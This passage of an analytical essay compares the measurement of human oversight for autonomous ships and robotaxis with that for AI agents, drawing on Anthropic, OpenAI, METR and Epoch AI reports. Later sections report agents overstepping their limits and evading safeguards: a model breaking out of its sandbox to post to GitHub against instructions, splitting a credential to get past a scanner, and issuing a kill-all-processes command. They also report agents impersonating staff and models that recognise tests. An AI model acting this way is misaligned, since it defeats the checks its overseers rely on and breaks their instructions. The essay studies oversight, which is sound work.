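- crashes and other dangerous events, whether or not anyone was hurt.

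A company could improve one of these measures at the expense of safety, but improving all of them that way would be harder. If cars proceed when unsure instead of requesting help, requests fall, but dangerous events or visits by roadside staff should eventually rise. Companies could give the regulator detailed accounts of near misses and failed transfers in confidence, with names removed before anyone publishes the lessons.

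Somebody would also have to check the figures, because otherwise companies that counted takeovers honestly would look worse than those that undercounted. In a crewed trial, a regulator could compare a sample of a company's reported takeovers with the vehicle's log and the video from the cab. For a ship, a surveyor could do the same with the log that IMO already requires, provided the owner keeps it for more than 30 days.

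The rules should apply before a company removes its crew, while local operators are still there to record what they do. Once they have gone, nobody can reconstruct how many small problems they fixed. IMO has a better opportunity to get this right than road regulators do, because few autonomous ships are in service and the template has not been written yet, whereas thousands of robotaxis already run under definitions their owners chose.

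## Can the same method build trust in AI agents that work on computers?

Developers of AI agents also choose their own definitions of human input, and some began to publish the results in 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, using outside services or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells an agent for programmers called Claude Code. When a user asks it to fix a bug, it might read the relevant files, edit them, run a test and try again if the test fails. Each use of a tool is a tool call.

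An agent has no crew, but a person can do a similar job in three ways:

| What the person does | When they can act | Closest equivalent on a ship | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each step | Before the action | A watchkeeper who accepts a course change | A dangerous step that looks routine |
| Watches and interrupts | During the work | A crew member standing by at the helm | Anything that is over in a second |
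| Reviews the result | Afterwards | A surveyor who reads the log | Harm that the result doesn't show |

The user's physical distance from the computer hardly matters, because someone on another continent can see the same screen and press the same keys as someone sitting beside it. Timing matters much more, because an agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can read the command. In Rødseth and Wennersberg's terms, the operator needs at least a few seconds to respond, and the deadline may be close to zero. Someone who is watching can stop an hour of work that is going wrong, but only a check beforehand can stop a single fast command.

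A later review is enough if someone can undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls its customers' agents made were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But agents make many calls. If irreversible ones were spread evenly, the chance of at least one in a task with 100 calls would be

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

In practice they probably cluster, so many tasks have none and a few have several. Reviewers are also short of time. Human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

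### What users do with experience

At the time of Anthropic's study, Claude Code required approval for every action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 percent of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) If Anthropic reported interruptions the way companies in California reported disengagements, Claude Code would look almost twice as bad with the more experienced users, though both groups used the same product.

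Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch, intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, and they may be unusual people. Everyone in this part of the study had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day.

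Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, much as a robotaxi requests remote assistance. On the most complex tasks, it does this more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason, accounting for 35 percent of these stops, is to offer a choice between approaches. Counts of human input should separate these stops from interruptions, because an agent that asks a good question early may save its user from stepping in later.

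Ships' crews tend to take control in the hardest places, but the agents that Anthropic's customers build get less human involvement on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87 percent of these agents' tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

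### How much is an approval worth?

A user can approve a permission prompt without reviewing it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate could be sensible.

To find out whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were under evaluation but not for what. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software checks each action and blocks risky ones. The published totals imply this breakdown:

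| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with research on people who watch reliable machines.

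A human backup would matter only for the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Testers refused six of these, or 5 percent. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16. The same commands were apparently hard for both people and software to catch. Adding this kind of human approval to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic had a product to promote, and its testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Programmers with their own code at risk might do better. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that each of thousands of approvals involved an inspection.

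Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. The share of sessions without manual approval is now a weaker measure of users' trust, because a session can start in auto mode without the user choosing it.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic also measures how far its own staff rely on agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

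"Leads" means AL4 on a scale of AI involvement. The research institute Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises, and AI can do most of the work. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5. The 26 percent therefore describes supervised work, and it can't be compared with *Ranger*'s 97 percent, which was a share of time.

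Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If a model overrates the work by the same amount every month, the level is wrong but the upward trend is probably real. If a newer model rates the same work higher than the last one did, the ratings could rise without any change in the work. Anthropic could check for this by having one model rate the work from both months again and having people rate a random sample.

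Asking staff isn't obviously better. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, framing and questions of the staff survey behind it. Anthropic gave outside reviewers extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing, and reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted material.

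Anthropic's AI agents get little direct human attention compared with a robotaxi fleet. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews transcripts afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 a week, and passes about 50 of those to a person. Staff also supervise their own agents.

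OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The hours are an estimate of human working time, so the agent may have finished much sooner. A task that needed one short hint counts the same as one that needed ten corrections, and the figure leaves out failed tasks. An AI classifier judged the outcomes here as well.

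OpenAI also published a measure similar to operator-hours per vehicle-hour. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 0.32 human hours per agent hour. The human hours include work unrelated to agents, so supervision must have taken less time than that.

### OpenAI withdraws access and restores some of it

In mid-2026 OpenAI took autonomy away from an agent because of its record, then restored part of it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had been giving some staff limited, monitored access to a model built to work by itself for very long periods. This use exposed behaviour the company's tests had missed.

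In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit them to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to cut it off from the internet, and submitted the results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries, so review after the event could not undo the disclosure.

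In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step could look harmless by itself, so a person approving one step at a time might have approved them all.

OpenAI paused access and made four main changes. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had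 seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command did no harm only because it timed out. The damage would have been limited to that machine, so the label may be fair, but a shipping regulator would want it recorded as a near miss.

A careful flag state might require a ship to go through the same sequence of pause, repair, replay and limited return. But the published evidence is thin. OpenAI did not report the number of sessions, hours or blocked actions, so nobody outside the company can calculate even a 3/n limit for the weeks since access returned.

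OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, it shut down the service that ran its training environments because it had found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with more restrictions and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. When it further restricted its Astra model in August, the computing power used for Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Much of the work therefore moved to models that need records of their own.

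### Many trials and short-lived models

Agents build up hours of use far faster than ships or cars. Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the roughly 235,000 people in the company's sample all did so, they would add 4.7 million hours a week, more than 20 times the estimated driving time of Waymo's fleet in February.

More use also creates more chances to fail. Anthropic's internal agents made over a billion decisions in August. If none had caused a serious accident, the upper limit on the accident rate would be about three per billion decisions. At August's pace, that limit would still allow about three serious accidents a month, even though it sounds like an aviation standard.

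The volume of decisions is more useful for dealing with how quickly models are replaced. Between February and August 2026, Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, with other versions in between, and each update reduces the value of the previous model's record. A new model that handled 1 percent of the company's August workload would make 10 million decisions in a month. Developers can also replay old incidents on it before release. This works well for common, quick failures but less well for a model that runs for weeks, because a failure that develops over two weeks still takes that long to observe.

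The 99.9th percentile length of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, with no sharp jumps when new models came out. Anthropic thinks growing trust among heavy users may be part of the reason. If so, some of them seem to carry their trust over from one model to the next before the new one has a track record.

### Limits that an agent can get around

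A ship's approval can specify a fjord and a maximum wave height, but a user can ask an agent to do almost anything. Even a narrow task can have unclear limits, as in the case of the conflicting instructions about Slack and GitHub. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about three events in October 2026, when agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's real website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data.

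The best approach is to limit what an agent can access without restricting its task. Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, has a category of actions that it should never approve, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside site. Its fallback state is manual approval, which it returns to after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. A developer could then keep separate records for agents that can only read files, agents that can change them and agents that can send data out.

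OpenAI's sandbox was a limit of this kind, and its model spent an hour looking for a way out and found one. Unlike a car with a speed cap, an agent may try to get around its limits, so its record of staying within them should include failed attempts to leave.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can apparently tell when they are being tested. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI's method for simulating a release made this less likely, which implies that it happens in ordinary tests. Suppose a model completes 10,000 test tasks without a failure, but recognises 90 percent of them as tests and is careful only in those. Only the other 1,000 tasks are evidence about normal use, so the upper limit that the tests put on its failure rate is ten times higher than it appears. Nobody knows the real percentage, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal it.

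Developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real work. OpenAI's simulation drew on about 1.3 million real conversations with identifying details removed. For coding agents, it used 120,000 internal runs and simulated the tool calls, so nothing reached a live system. This is close to shadow mode and has a similar weakness, because a simulated tool may not respond as the real one would. Half the predictions were off by more than a factor of 1.5. For a prediction of 10 problems per million conversations, an error of that size would mean the real number was about 7 or 15.

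OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved during monitored use, which is some evidence that observation doesn't always produce good behaviour. In its comments to the user, it described how it was getting past the scanner. But a model that concealed such steps would have left a record with fewer signs of misbehaviour.

Developers can also keep monitoring software running indefinitely after the trial ends to check every agent's actions, whereas a safety driver has to leave the car before it becomes driverless. As long as the agent can't evade the monitor, its behaviour while monitored is then what matters. A good record with the monitor on supports continued use with monitoring, but is much weaker evidence that developers could safely switch the monitor off.
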